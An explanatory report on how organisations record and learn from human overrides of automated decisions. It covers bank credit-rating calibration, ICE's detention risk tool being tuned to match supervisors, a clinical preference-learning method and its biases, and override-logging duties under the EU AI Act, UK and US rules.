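| Moved from C to D | 100 | 7 | 7.0% |
| Grade C after overrides | 900 | 13 | 1.4% |
| Grade D after overrides | 500 | 27 | 5.4% |

The bank applies D's PD to all 500 borrowers who end up in D, including the 100 that analysts put there. If it calibrates on the model's original grades, it will understate D's risk by using 5.0%, and overstate C's risk by using 2.0% instead of 1.4%.

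Across both grades, the bank in this example would still overestimate defaults. It would expect 18 in C and 25 in D, or 43 in total, when only 40 borrowers defaulted. Upgrades have the opposite effect. Suppose the analysts had instead moved 100 borrowers from D to C, and four of them defaulted. C would then have 24 defaults among 1,100 borrowers (2.2%), and D would have 16 among 300 (5.3%). Using the original PDs, the bank would expect only 37 defaults. Both grades would have default rates above their PDs, even though the upgraded borrowers were slightly safer than the average borrower in D.

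A bank has to calibrate its model on data from at least the most recent five years, and the EBA wants the default rates to reflect a mix of good and bad years. Analysts' decisions from several years ago therefore still affect the PDs the bank uses today. If the bank has changed its override policy since then, it has to work out how the change affected the number and type of overrides.

Banks also downgrade borrowers as a precaution when data are missing or out of date. Under the guidelines, they should leave these downgrades out when they calculate default rates. Suppose the bank in the first example puts another 100 companies in D because their accounts are too old, and two of them default. If it counts them, D's default rate falls from 5.4% to 4.8%, and the bank will underestimate the risk of the borrowers who belong there. The bank can't separate the two kinds of downgrade if its log records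 only "moved from C to D".

### What calibration can't fix

The model in the first example was well calibrated before anyone overrode it. If C's PD was 2.0%, the bank should have expected the 20 defaults it saw among 1,000 borrowers. But C contained 100 borrowers with a much higher default rate. If the analysts had picked 100 borrowers from C at random, about two would have defaulted, and the chance of seven or more defaults would have been less than 1%.

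Recalibration can't identify those borrowers because it doesn't change how the model ranks people within a segment. The bank has to improve the model's discrimination instead, and the recorded reasons are most useful for this. The ECB asks banks to sort overrides by root cause and look for any situation that keeps prompting the same adjustment, since the remedy may be a new variable.

Perhaps 60 of the 100 downgraded companies depended on a single customer, and six of those 60 defaulted, compared with one of the other 40. The bank could then find out what share of each borrower's sales goes to its largest customer and test whether adding this figure improves the model. It would need the figure for all 1,400 borrowers, including those whose grades nobody changed, to learn whether dependence on one customer predicts default in general or only when an analyst already has other worries.

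Before switching to the new model, the bank should run the old and new versions side by side and compare their predictions with actual defaults. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) recommends this kind of parallel test whenever a bank adjusts a model. If the new version performs no better, the bank probably needs to revise it further before using it.

### Did the overrides improve the ratings?

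To compare a model's performance before and after overrides, a bank needs both the model's original grades and the final grades. One common measure is the probability that a random borrower who defaulted had a worse grade than a random borrower who didn't, counting a tie as half. A model that ranks no better than chance scores 50%. In the first example, the model's own grades score 61% and the grades after overrides score 66%, so the analysts improved the ranking.

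The comparison can still make the analysts look more accurate than they are. A bank may record a borrower as in default because staff judge it unlikely to pay, before it has missed many payments. If the analyst who downgraded a company also makes that judgment, the default will seem to confirm the downgrade. The ECB wants banks to check that different people apply such labels in the same way. A bank could also repeat the analysis using only defaults that resulted from missed payments.

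A downgrade can also lead the bank to refuse the loan, which brings back the problem of selective labels, or to lend less, which makes repayment easier. Upgraded borrowers are easier to study because they usually get their loans.

Banks have a legal duty to analyse overrides by person, but one person may make too few for the outcomes to show much. Suppose an analyst upgrades 30 borrowers from D to C in a year. If she is right and each has a 2% chance of defaulting, there is a 55% chance that none will. If she is wrong about all of them and each has a 5% chance, there is still a 21% chance that none will. One year without a default is therefore weak evidence that her upgrades were sound. Several years of records would help, as would reading the reasons she gave. The bank should also look at who approved the upgrades, because the same person may have approved poor decisions by several analysts.

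### What a missing record costs

A bank can't always calibrate on past overrides, because it may have lost the records or changed its rating grades since. One bank asked the EBA whether it could leave overrides out when calibrating a new model and deal with them later in its annual reviews.

The bank had some good arguments against simulating overrides. Analysts can't realistically review every borrower for every year in the sample and decide how they would have overridden a model that didn't exist then. They also wouldn't yet know the new model well enough to tell when it was wrong. Simulated overrides could introduce errors of their own, possibly making the estimated probabilities of default (PDs) too low.

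A new model may already include the information that prompted the old overrides. For example, if the model now accounts for a company's dependence on a single customer, analysts no longer need to downgrade the company for it by hand. Applying the old downgrades as well would count the same risk twice.

The bank proposed letting analysts use the new model for a while, then comparing actual default rates with the probabilities of default (PDs) before and after overrides. In the example of upgrades, the model gave the 100 borrowers a PD of 5%, the analysts moved them to a grade with a PD of 2%, and 4% defaulted. The analysts were right that these borrowers were safer than the model predicted, but upgraded them too far. The bank would correct its PDs once it saw a pattern like this.

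The European Banking Authority (EBA) accepted that past grades may be missing or no longer appropriate, but it still requires the bank to act now. The bank has to treat the gap as a deficiency in its data, adjust the probability of default (PD) as far as it can, and add a margin of conservatism to cover the remaining uncertainty. It must check each year whether the margin is still the right size.

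The adjustment and the margin do different jobs. The adjustment corrects a known bias, so it can raise or lower the PD. The margin can only raise it. The EBA's guidelines divide the margin into three parts:

*PD = best estimate + A + B + C*

Category A covers faults in data and methods, including missing override records. Category B covers changes such as new lending standards, and category C covers ordinary statistical error. C must be above zero, but A and B can be zero if the bank has no deficiencies of those kinds.

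In a simplified example for grade D, the bank knows that the default rate before overrides was 5.0%, but it has lost its record of the overrides. The ECB suggests having staff re-rate a representative sample of borrowers under the current override policy. If the sample implies a default rate of 5.4%, the bank raises its estimate by 0.4 percentage points. The bank then adds 0.3 points under A because the sample is small, and 0.5 points under C, which it would have needed anyway. The resulting PD is 6.2%, compared with 5.9% if the bank had kept complete records.

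That difference of 0.3 points comes from the missing records. If the bank has lent €500 million in grade D and expects to lose 40% of any loan that defaults, the difference adds €0.6 million to its calculated expected losses, and the bank will usually need more capital too. Banks must report the margin to management by category. They can reduce it as they repair the data, which gives them a financial reason to keep better records. The guidelines also say that a bank that adds a margin must still fix the fault.

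The rule could discourage the kind of improvement that override records are supposed to produce. A bank that studies its overrides, finds a missing variable and builds a better model may have to add a margin because its old overrides no longer fit the new grades. The margin has to be proportionate to the uncertainty, so it should be small if a good sample shows that the old overrides hardly matter any more.

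### The United States drops the subject

American regulators used to give clear advice on overrides. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on models, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017 with technical changes.

The FDIC tells banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides perform. If overrides are frequent, or if they consistently improve the model's performance, this is "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment". If analysts keep improving the ratings in the same way, they probably have information that the bank could build into the model and apply to every borrower.

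The EU rules focus instead on how staff use overrides. The EBA asks banks to correct this use if the overrides make the model's predictions significantly worse. A bank would do well to follow both approaches.

| | Overrides improve the ratings | Overrides don't improve the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Few overrides | Keep allowing them and watch for repeated reasons | Review the individual cases and the criteria |
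| Many overrides | Look for information to add to the model | Tighten the criteria, and find out why staff distrust the model |

Some overrides are mistakes, and others are made to secure a sale. These overrides show a weakness in the bank's controls, and the model may be fine. The FDIC's text therefore goes too far when it describes overrides in general as an indication that the model has limitations or isn't performing as intended.

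On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, doesn't mention overrides. It discusses user feedback, comparisons of a model's output with real outcomes, and "overlays", which are adjustments to a model's results. A bank could keep an override log for any of these purposes, but the guidance doesn't recommend or require one.

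The new guidance is also weaker and narrower than the old. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor model control leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. By contrast, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco told banks in *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) that the old guidance applied, as appropriate, to every banking organisation the Federal Reserve supervised.

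SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses a language model to draft credit assessments must therefore decide for itself how to record analysts' corrections. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces plans to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, so more guidance may follow. The bulletin also withdraws the OCC's handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

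Override records are easy to neglect because keeping them takes work now, but they become useful only years later, once enough loans have defaulted. An American bank isn't subject to the EU's margin of conservatism, and if no supervisor asks for the log, the bank may not notice that its records are missing until it needs them. Lighter requirements still have some merit, because a small bank with one simple model may learn little from a formal analysis of a dozen overrides a year, and a large bank has its own reasons to want accurate ratings.

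### Recalibrate or replace

The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) requires banks to recalibrate or replace a model that staff override frequently and materially, which is the opposite of the approach in the new American guidance. The rule covers all types of model, not only credit rating models. A bank's risk managers must review overrides by its business lines before the overrides take effect, and the board receives reports on them.

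The rule also forbids banks from ignoring an approved model because they dislike its output for commercial reasons. This sensibly guards against lenders who object to a model only when it stops them from lending.

Forcing the bank to act prevents it from leaving a bad model in use for years while staff work around it. But the choice between recalibrating and replacing is too narrow. In the first example, the bank might have needed to add only one variable. The analysis of causes, which CBUAE also requires, should therefore come first.

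### Should banks limit the number of overrides?

The EU and UAE rules both require limits on overrides, but neither sets a number, so each bank has to choose its own. For example, a bank might let analysts improve a grade by at most two steps and require a review if they override more than 10% of any model's ratings.

The main argument for limits on overrides is that incentives can bias them. Lenders whose pay or targets depend on making loans will object to a grade that is too low far more often than to one that is too high. The FDIC warns that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. Optimism may have a similar effect even without a financial motive, as it seems to have had among the sales forecasters whose upward adjustments were so often inaccurate. A limit chosen in advance is also harder to explain away than a vague promise to investigate if overrides become "excessive".

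This argument supports limiting upgrades much more than limiting downgrades, and the EU rules reflect that. The EBA says that banks should not restrict the scale of conservative overrides, but should restrict overrides that lower the estimated risk. Its maximum override rate seems to cover both directions, though, so many justified downgrades could still breach it. The bank would then have to take "adequate measures", which could mean improving the model rather than telling analysts to stop downgrading.

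Such a wave is most likely when conditions change suddenly. If a flood closes factories across a region, analysts will know within days, but the companies' accounts may not show the damage until the following year. A strict cap would block all but the first few downgrades when the model was least reliable.

A cap on overrides can also lead analysts to express disagreement in ways the log doesn't record. An analyst who has used up her overrides may give a company a higher mark for the quality of its management, which improves its grade without counting as an override. Counsellors in Polish job centres did something similar when they chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted. The ECB expects banks to have different analysts independently re-rate a sample of borrowers when human judgment is the main part of a rating. That would help reveal inflated marks, which makes it especially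 useful for a bank with strict limits on overrides.

Simple override rates are also misleading for small groups. If a bank's analysts override 5% of ratings on average and its limit is 10%, three overrides in a group of 20 borrowers would breach the limit, and this will happen by chance in about one year out of 13. In a group of 2,000, a breach would almost never happen by chance. A simple rate also leaves out size, so a one-step change on a small loan counts the same as a five-step change on a huge one.

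The right limit on overrides also depends on how much data the model is based on. The ECB expects banks to rely more on a statistical model when it is based on many relevant observations. A model built on thousands of defaults among small shops should therefore be overridden less often than one built on a handful of defaults among shipping companies.

On balance, a bank should set a firm limit on how far one analyst can upgrade a borrower and send larger changes to someone who gains nothing from the loan. Exceeding a limit on the overall override rate should trigger a review, but analysts should stay free to override in the meantime. The review should count upgrades and downgrades separately, weight them by loan size, and also examine models with almost no overrides.

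## When does learning from overrides make a system worse?

A bank eventually finds out which borrowers default, so it can check whether its analysts' overrides were right before building them into a model. An organisation that skips this check may only teach its system to copy what staff already do. This happened, at least in part, with the tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to help decide whom to detain.

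### A tool adjusted to agree with its users

When ICE arrests somebody it wants to deport, it can often choose whether to detain them while their case proceeds. Since January 2013, officers nationwide have used the Risk Classification Assessment to help them decide. The program gives people points for their criminal record and for signs that they might abscond, then rates their danger to the public and their risk of absconding as low, medium or high. It originally combined the two ratings into one of four results: release, detention with the option of paying a bond, detention without bond, or "supervisor to determine", which means no recommendation. A supervisor makes the final decision and has to explain any departure from the recommendation. Reformers hoped the tool would reduce detention by reserving it for people who were dangerous or likely to abscond.

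In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) describe the scoring rules and internal memos, which they obtained by suing the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent agency. They are firm critics of immigration detention, but the documents are the government's own. Their figures from February 2013, soon after the national launch, show how far supervisors departed from the tool's recommendations.

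| | Tool's recommendation | Supervisors' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 47% | 76% |
| Detain with bond | 33% | 15% |
| Release | 0.8% | 10% |
| Supervisor to determine | 20% | Not applicable |

Supervisors were overriding 25% of the recommendations. Few of these overrides can have reversed a recommendation to release someone, because the tool recommended release for fewer than one person in 100. The largest group of overrides involved people in expedited removal, a fast form of deportation without a court hearing. The tool recommended detention with bond, and supervisors changed this to detention without bond. According to Evans and Koulish, the law makes detention mandatory for this group, so the tool was missing a rule. DHS had added the rule by August 2013, which was a reasonable correction.

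The second-largest group involved drunk driving. In about 30% of these cases, supervisors refused the bond that the tool recommended. Some field offices automatically detained anyone with a drunk-driving arrest, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. These overrides reflected local custom, and the figures don't show whether the people were dangerous.

### What ICE changed, and why

The tool went through 19 versions between 2012 and 2016, some of them during its pilot. Three changes matter most here.

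| Date | Main change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Higher scores for some offences, lower thresholds, fewer bond recommendations | To match ICE's priorities and supervisors' actual decisions, and so reduce overrides |
| February 2015 | Recent entry to the country replaces most signs of flight risk, and bond recommendations end | President Obama's new enforcement priorities |
| June 2017 | Release recommendations end | President Trump's executive order on immigration enforcement |

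The 2014 change is the clearest case of learning from overrides. ICE wrote in its memo that the change would bring the tool closer to "the actual Detain/Release decisions currently being generated" by staff. Under the old rules, a person whose only offence was a recent conviction for possessing a drug other than marijuana scored 2 points, and anything up to 4 counted as a low risk to public safety. Under the new rules, the same person scored 4 points and became a medium risk, because the low category stopped at 3.

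If this person also had a low flight risk, the result changed from "release" to "supervisor to determine". Before 2014, a supervisor who detained them had to override the tool and give a reason. After the change, the supervisor could detain them without doing either. The override rate would fall even if every decision stayed the same.

The override rate fell from nearly 22% in the tool's first year to 7.6% after the 2014 changes, according to a 2015 DHS review cited in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. Meanwhile, the share of people ICE detained rose slightly, from about 90% to 92%, according to figures in *Punishing with Impunity*, a later article by Koulish and Evans (2021). The mix of people arrested may also have changed, so the rise could have other causes.

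Some of the 2014 adjustments were more lenient. ICE lowered the scores for petty theft and illegal re-entry, and the tool began to recommend release for people with a low risk to public safety and a medium flight risk. But Evans and Koulish found that ICE based the new treatment of criminal records on supervisors' decisions, not on evidence that people rated low-risk had committed new crimes after release. They also asked for the data behind the risk factors and their weights but received none.

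The later changes tied the tool to the government's enforcement priorities. In 2015, it began giving 14 points for entering the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014, and 9 points were enough for a high flight risk rating. It also stopped counting whether somebody had previously absconded or broken the terms of a bond. Koulish and Evans argue that officials used officers' dissent as a core measure of the tool's success. The 2014 memo supports that claim, but the documents they cite for 2015 point mainly to policy as the source of the changes.

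After Reuters reported the final change in 2018, DHS gave a political reason for that step too, saying it had removed "release" to bring the tool into line with the executive order, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020), a working paper based on ICE's case data, dates the change to June 2017. An ICE spokesman pointed out that staff could still override the tool, according to Above the Law's *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool* (2018), which cites the Reuters report. But an officer now has to override the tool to release anybody. Overrides shaped the 2014 version and two presidents' policies shaped what followed, so overrides alone did not cause the tool to stop recommending release.

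### Staff preference or outcomes?

ICE adjusted the tool to match staff practice in 2014 and government policy after that. Calibrating it would instead have meant comparing the risk ratings with what people did after release. ICE could have started with the 9,986 people it released between January 2014 and February 2015, counting how many in each risk category missed a court date or committed a crime. These figures would not have shown what the detained people would have done, but they would have tested whether the ratings predicted the behavior of those released. Detaining more people reduced what ICE could learn this way.

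Staff practice is also a poor standard because the tool influences it. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* uses the suddenness of the 2017 change to measure its effect, and finds that releases fell by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The article also reports that before the change, officers had overridden recommendations to release well over half the time and recommendations to detain almost never. The recommendations to release had evidently led to some releases, even though officers usually rejected them. If ICE had checked the new version against decisions made after 2017, it would have found close agreement, but partly because the new version had changed those decisions.

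### Treating each override as a preference

Nobody at ICE needed machine learning to adjust the tool, since officials could edit the points by hand. Software can do something similar automatically. Singh and colleagues propose a method for clinical AI that borrows from the way companies train language models on people's choices between two answers. It treats an override as evidence that the clinician prefers the action taken to the one recommended:

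*P(a′ ≻ r) = σ(β(κ) × [R(s, a′, c) − R(s, r, c)])*

The symbols *r*, *s* and *c* stand for the recommendation, the patient's condition and the organisational context, as in the interaction record. The clinician's alternative is *a′*, and *≻* means "is preferred to". *R* is the value of an action given *s* and *c*, which the software has to learn. The logistic function, *σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)*, turns the difference in value into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and larger differences give probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

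The remaining symbols deal with skill. *κ* is the clinician's estimated skill in the relevant area of medicine, from 0 to 1, and *β* determines how much their choice counts:

*β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ*

Every clinician gets the baseline weight *β₀*, and one with full skill gets an extra *β₁*. Training searches for the values of *R* that make the recorded choices most probable, giving more weight to the choices of skilled clinicians.

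### How a good recommendation disappears

Singh and colleagues illustrate the need for weighting with SGLT2 inhibitors, which reduce the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. Suppose the system recommends one of these drugs, and 70% of clinicians override the recommendation and refer the patient to a cardiologist because they lack experience with the drug. The other 30% are skilled and accept the recommendation.

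If everyone's choice counts equally (*β* = 1), the software will estimate a 70% chance that a clinician prefers referral. This means it values referral 0.85 units above the drug, because σ(0.85) is about 70%, so it ranks referral first and stops recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. It removes recommendations that are correct but difficult to carry out, which may be the ones where clinicians most need help.

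Weighting by skill is meant to prevent this, but whether it does depends on numbers that the paper doesn't give. Singh and colleagues put the inexperienced clinicians' skill at about 0.2 but give no values for *β₀* and *β₁*. The table assumes that the other clinicians have the maximum skill of 1 and that *β₀* is 1.

| β₁ | Weight behind referral (70% of clinicians) | Weight behind the drug (30%) | Referral's share of the weight |
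|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 58% |
| 2.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.40 | 1.80 | 44% |

The drug comes out ahead only if *β₁* is more than 2.5 times *β₀*. At lower values, the weighted model makes the same mistake as the unweighted one, but with less confidence. (The table uses *β* only as a weight on each record. If *β* also stays inside the logistic function during training, *β₁* only has to exceed about 0.8 times *β₀*.) Singh and colleagues write that their framework resists suppression bias "by construction", which is too strong unless somebody has chosen *β₀* and *β₁* well.

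### Who counts as skilled?

The software also has to estimate each clinician's skill, partly from agreement with its own model. It alternates between two steps. First it holds the values of the actions fixed and gives a high skill score to clinicians whose choices those values predict well. Then it holds the skill scores fixed and updates the values.

We can see the danger by running the heart-failure example twice, with *β₀* at 1 and *β₁* at 5, and assuming that each clinician always makes the same choice. In the first run, the software starts by weighting all clinicians equally and rates referral as the better choice. The clinicians who refer now match its predictions, so it raises their skill to 1 and lowers the prescribing clinicians' skill to 0. Referral's share of the weight rises from 70% to 93%.

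In the second run, the software starts with the correct skill scores, perhaps based on training and experience. Referral gets 44% of the weight, so the software favors the drug. It then raises the scores of clinicians who prescribe and lowers the scores of those who refer, and referral's share falls to 28%. The two runs use the same overrides and no data on patient outcomes, yet they reach opposite conclusions, and the weight behind each conclusion grows.

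Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity. They would test the finished model against patients' outcomes, reject it if the actions it ranks higher are associated with worse outcomes, and start again with stronger initial assumptions about who is skilled. The safeguard is therefore the outcome test rather than the weighting. That test requires someone to separate the effects of a treatment from the clinician's reasons for choosing it, which raises the same difficulties as judging whether an override was right.

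Skilled people can also share the same mistake. If experienced doctors in a region all trained at the same hospital and picked up the same outdated habit, giving their choices extra weight will spread the habit faster than weighting everyone's choices equally. Singh and colleagues call this amplification bias. How an organisation is paid can have a similar effect. A clinic that earns money from referrals may give even its best doctors little reason to learn to prescribe the drug themselves, and software trained there will learn to recommend referrals.

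The failure that is hardest to notice begins once the system has stopped making a recommendation, because nobody can then override it or accept it and show that it was right. Singh and colleagues imagine an organisation that has trained its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override recommendations to refer, so the software makes fewer of them. A small group of patients who do need a cardiologist get worse, but the records describe their decline as ordinary heart failure rather than a missed referral.

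This system would look healthy on the usual measures, because overrides would be rare and the skill estimates would have settled. ICE's falling override rate shows that an override rate can fall for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Singh and colleagues nevertheless propose a falling override rate among skilled clinicians as a sign that recommendations are getting better. This is sensible only if someone also checks what the system no longer recommends.

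Singh and colleagues work for a company that has deployed such a system and has an interest in its success. They are unusually frank about the failures described here, and warn against treating their method as "the full safety story". But they report no validation results, and nobody has yet shown that the method produces better recommendations than a simpler approach, such as having a few specialists review the overrides.

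### Safeguards

The most important safeguard is a set of held-out outcomes, meaning results from cases the software never trained on. If patients whose treatment matched the new model's advice did worse than similar patients whose treatment didn't, the organisation should not release that model. It also has to wait long enough for these results. Singh and colleagues suggest updating the values of actions every month, but some of their outcomes, such as hospital admissions within 90 days, take three months to measure. The software could therefore be updated three times before anyone had the full results of the first update. An organisation could prevent this by running new versions only in the background until the results are available.

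Developers can learn little from held-out outcomes about an action that people have almost stopped taking. Singh and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing suppressed recommendations on held-out cases. An organisation could also occasionally show these recommendations to staff, if following and rejecting them are both safe. For example, a hospital group with 1,000 suitable heart-failure patients a year could restore the drug recommendation for a random 5%. If experienced doctors accepted 40 of the 50 recommendations, the group would have good reason to doubt that the software should have dropped it.

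Fifty patients would be too few to show that the drug helped. If 20% of similar patients were normally hospitalized during follow-up, a 26% reduction would lower this to about 15%, or two or three fewer admissions among the 50. A trial would need roughly 830 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Displaying recommendations occasionally is therefore a way to find those that deserve a proper study and to keep some evidence coming in.

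The organisation needs to check results separately for each affected group, because an average can hide harm to a minority. If skilled clinicians override a recommendation more often for minority patients without a medical reason, the software may learn to treat those patients differently. Singh and colleagues say that their method doesn't protect against this and needs a safeguard before it is used on a large scale. One option is to require the system to recommend a treatment equally often to each group, which is easy to check but wrong if one group needs the treatment more. Another is to require equal rates among the patients who would benefit, which is fairer but depends on good outcome data. Those data may be worse for some groups, for instance if poorer patients change insurers more often, so the organisation should also compare how many outcomes are missing in each group.

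The last safeguard is a log of what the system has stopped recommending. An ordinary override log can't provide this, because it contains only recommendations that the system made. Engineers can build the second log by running the same set of past cases through each new version and listing every recommendation that has disappeared. For ICE's 2014 update, one entry might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
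|---|---|
| What stopped | Recommending release for a person with a low flight risk and one recent drug-possession conviction |
| When | January 2014 |
| Why | To match supervisors' decisions and reduce overrides |
| Evidence from outcomes | None |
| Date of next review | None |

An entry like this would have given anyone reviewing the update an obvious reason to ask about the fourth line. It would also have helped people outside the agency. When Evans and Koulish first requested the rules behind the risk scores, DHS replied that it had no such records, and they needed a federal lawsuit to find out what the tool had stopped recommending.

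## What do AI laws and standards require to be recorded?

A law can require an organisation to let staff override a system, to log each override, to record the reason, or to use the records. An organisation can meet one of these duties without meeting the others. The water utility could give its operators a "reject" button but store nothing when they press it. It could store the operator's staff number and the time, but not the reason. It could also collect detailed reasons and never read them.

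EU banking rules require banks to log overrides, give reasons for them and analyse the results. General AI laws are much patchier, and most don't require a reason.

### The EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the AI Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review reports that stand-alone systems such as hiring tools now have until 2 December 2027. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law, such as medical devices. Older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

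According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines state that a system can be high-risk even if a person always makes the final decision. The water utility's pump system could therefore fall under the rules if the utility were in the EU and the system counted as a safety component of the water supply.

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act cover human oversight, but neither requires anyone to record an override. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops or sells the system) must design it so that its overseers can override its output in any particular situation. Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation that uses it) must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

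The main rule on logs is *Article 12*, which requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. It sets out what the log is for, including identifying risks and helping providers and deployers monitor the system, but it doesn't list overrides among the events to record. A log without overrides would serve those purposes badly, so there is a good argument that a system should log at least the overrides people make on its screen. But if an operator leaves the pump running without clicking "reject", the system has no event to log.

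The Act specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which can match faces in a crowd against a police list. The log must include the times of use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Normally two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The log doesn't have to include their reasons for accepting or rejecting the match.

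None of these articles requires anyone to record the reason for an override. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which turns the Act into a checklist for finding gaps in a company's compliance, does not require one either. Its mandatory log fields are the system's ID, the time, the input, the output, the operator's ID and any risk flags. Overriding appears in the checklist only as something the system must make possible.

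*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a broader reading of the Act, under which logging inputs, outputs and errors is not enough when people and AI work together. The paper's reason is that many serious failures come from poor oversight or confusion about who is responsible for what. This is a sensible account of what a good log needs, but the Act's text leaves open which events are relevant, and a court might not interpret it so broadly.

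Deployers must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other laws (particularly on data protection) provide otherwise. Six months would be enough for the logs on the utility's pumps but not for those on a bank's loans. The rule covers only automatic logs, so if operators type their reasons into a separate maintenance database, the utility could probably delete the reasons without breaking this rule, as long as it kept the logs of their clicks.

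The Act has stronger rules on using what people learn about a system in use. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, so that they can improve the systems and correct them in good time (Recital 155). But the article only refers to data that deployers "may" provide, so a provider can't count on receiving anyone's override log. Deployers must monitor the system and inform the provider "where relevant". If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities, and stop using it.

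### How a reason could become compulsory anyway

A provider can require reasons for overrides through its instructions for use. Article 14 lets providers specify oversight measures for deployers to carry out, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions. If the pump system's instructions told operators to enter a reason for every override, a utility that ignored them might be breaking the law.

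An organisation may also need to record why its staff overrode a recommendation so that it can explain the decision to the person affected. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) points out that people subject to high-risk systems have a right to a meaningful explanation from the deployer. If a recruiter rejects an applicant whom the software ranked first and she asks why, the employer can't explain the rejection by describing how the software scored her.

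The Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, cover only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on compliance is to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The Commission also has until 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk duties apply, to publish guidance and a template for monitoring systems after sale.

Technical standards may settle whether systems have to log overrides. The international standards body ISO was close to publishing one, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, in June 2026. According to a summary by the German engineering association VDE, log entries are triggered by routine operation, automated monitoring, and interventions by users or operators. An operator's override would therefore create an entry, but the entry might not include the reason for the override.

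Europe is drafting its own standards to go with the Act. One draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers logging and has a clause on events that help deployers monitor a system. Its companion on human oversight, which the German standards body DIN published as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and one on testing for automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system. DIN accepted comments on the oversight draft until 7 October 2026. Standards are usually voluntary, but Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) explains that once these are harmonised with the Act, authorities will presume that a company that follows them complies with the parts of the Act they cover. The drafts could still change before then.

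### The UK's audit toolkit

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, is much clearer that reasons should be recorded. In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, it expects organisations to log when a reviewer overrides an AI decision and why. It also expects them to log the "considerations" behind reviewers' final decisions, which seems to include decisions to accept the AI's decision.

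These are a regulator's expectations, and an organisation could try to satisfy the law in another way. But the ICO warns that review which is only a formality may breach data-protection law, because it removes people's protection against fully automated decisions. An organisation that records no reasons would need other evidence that its reviewers did more than approve whatever the system produced.

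In the toolkit, the ICO also expects reviewers to have manageable caseloads, suitable training, and enough independence to influence senior managers. Poland's job centres stored every change in their software, but they would have had trouble meeting this standard because staff had about five minutes per interview and saw a warning on the screen.

The ICO also warns that reviewers can corrupt a system by introducing errors it would not otherwise have made. It wants organisations to be able to review decisions again and overturn them, for example if there is "one rogue human reviewer". Suppose a reviewer at an insurer wrongly rejects 300 claims from one neighbourhood, and engineers then train a new model on 10,000 decisions that include hers. The insurer has to reconsider the 300 claims, remove those rejections from the training data and retrain the model. It can do this only if both the log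 and the training data link each decision to its reviewer.

### American rules

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Its item MANAGE 4.1 recommends that organisations monitor systems after deployment, with ways to capture and evaluate user input and mechanisms for "appeal and override". Unlike an override by staff, an appeal lets the affected person object. The item doesn't specify what a record of either should contain.

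The federal certification rule for health-record software is more concrete. Under 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), certified software must let users give feedback on certain decision-support alerts and must be able to export it with the alert, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. Doctors don't have to give feedback, so a hospital can meet the rule with a log that contains no reasons. The feedback requirement covers alerts based on published evidence but not predictive models, where reasons would be harder to reconstruct. In December 2025 the health department proposed cutting back much of its certification programme, so developers should check the current text of the rule.

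Some states regulate the decision itself. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, covers health insurers' denials of claims and prior authorisation requests as medically unnecessary. Before an insurer issues such a denial, a medical director must review it individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source, according to Knight in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by the software vendor CureIS Healthcare.

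Most override forms make it harder to reject a recommendation than to accept it. Under the Arizona law, accepting is harder when the system recommends denying a claim, because a director who agrees has to review the case herself. She faces no extra step if she wants to pay the claim. This makes sense because a wrongful denial can leave a patient without treatment.

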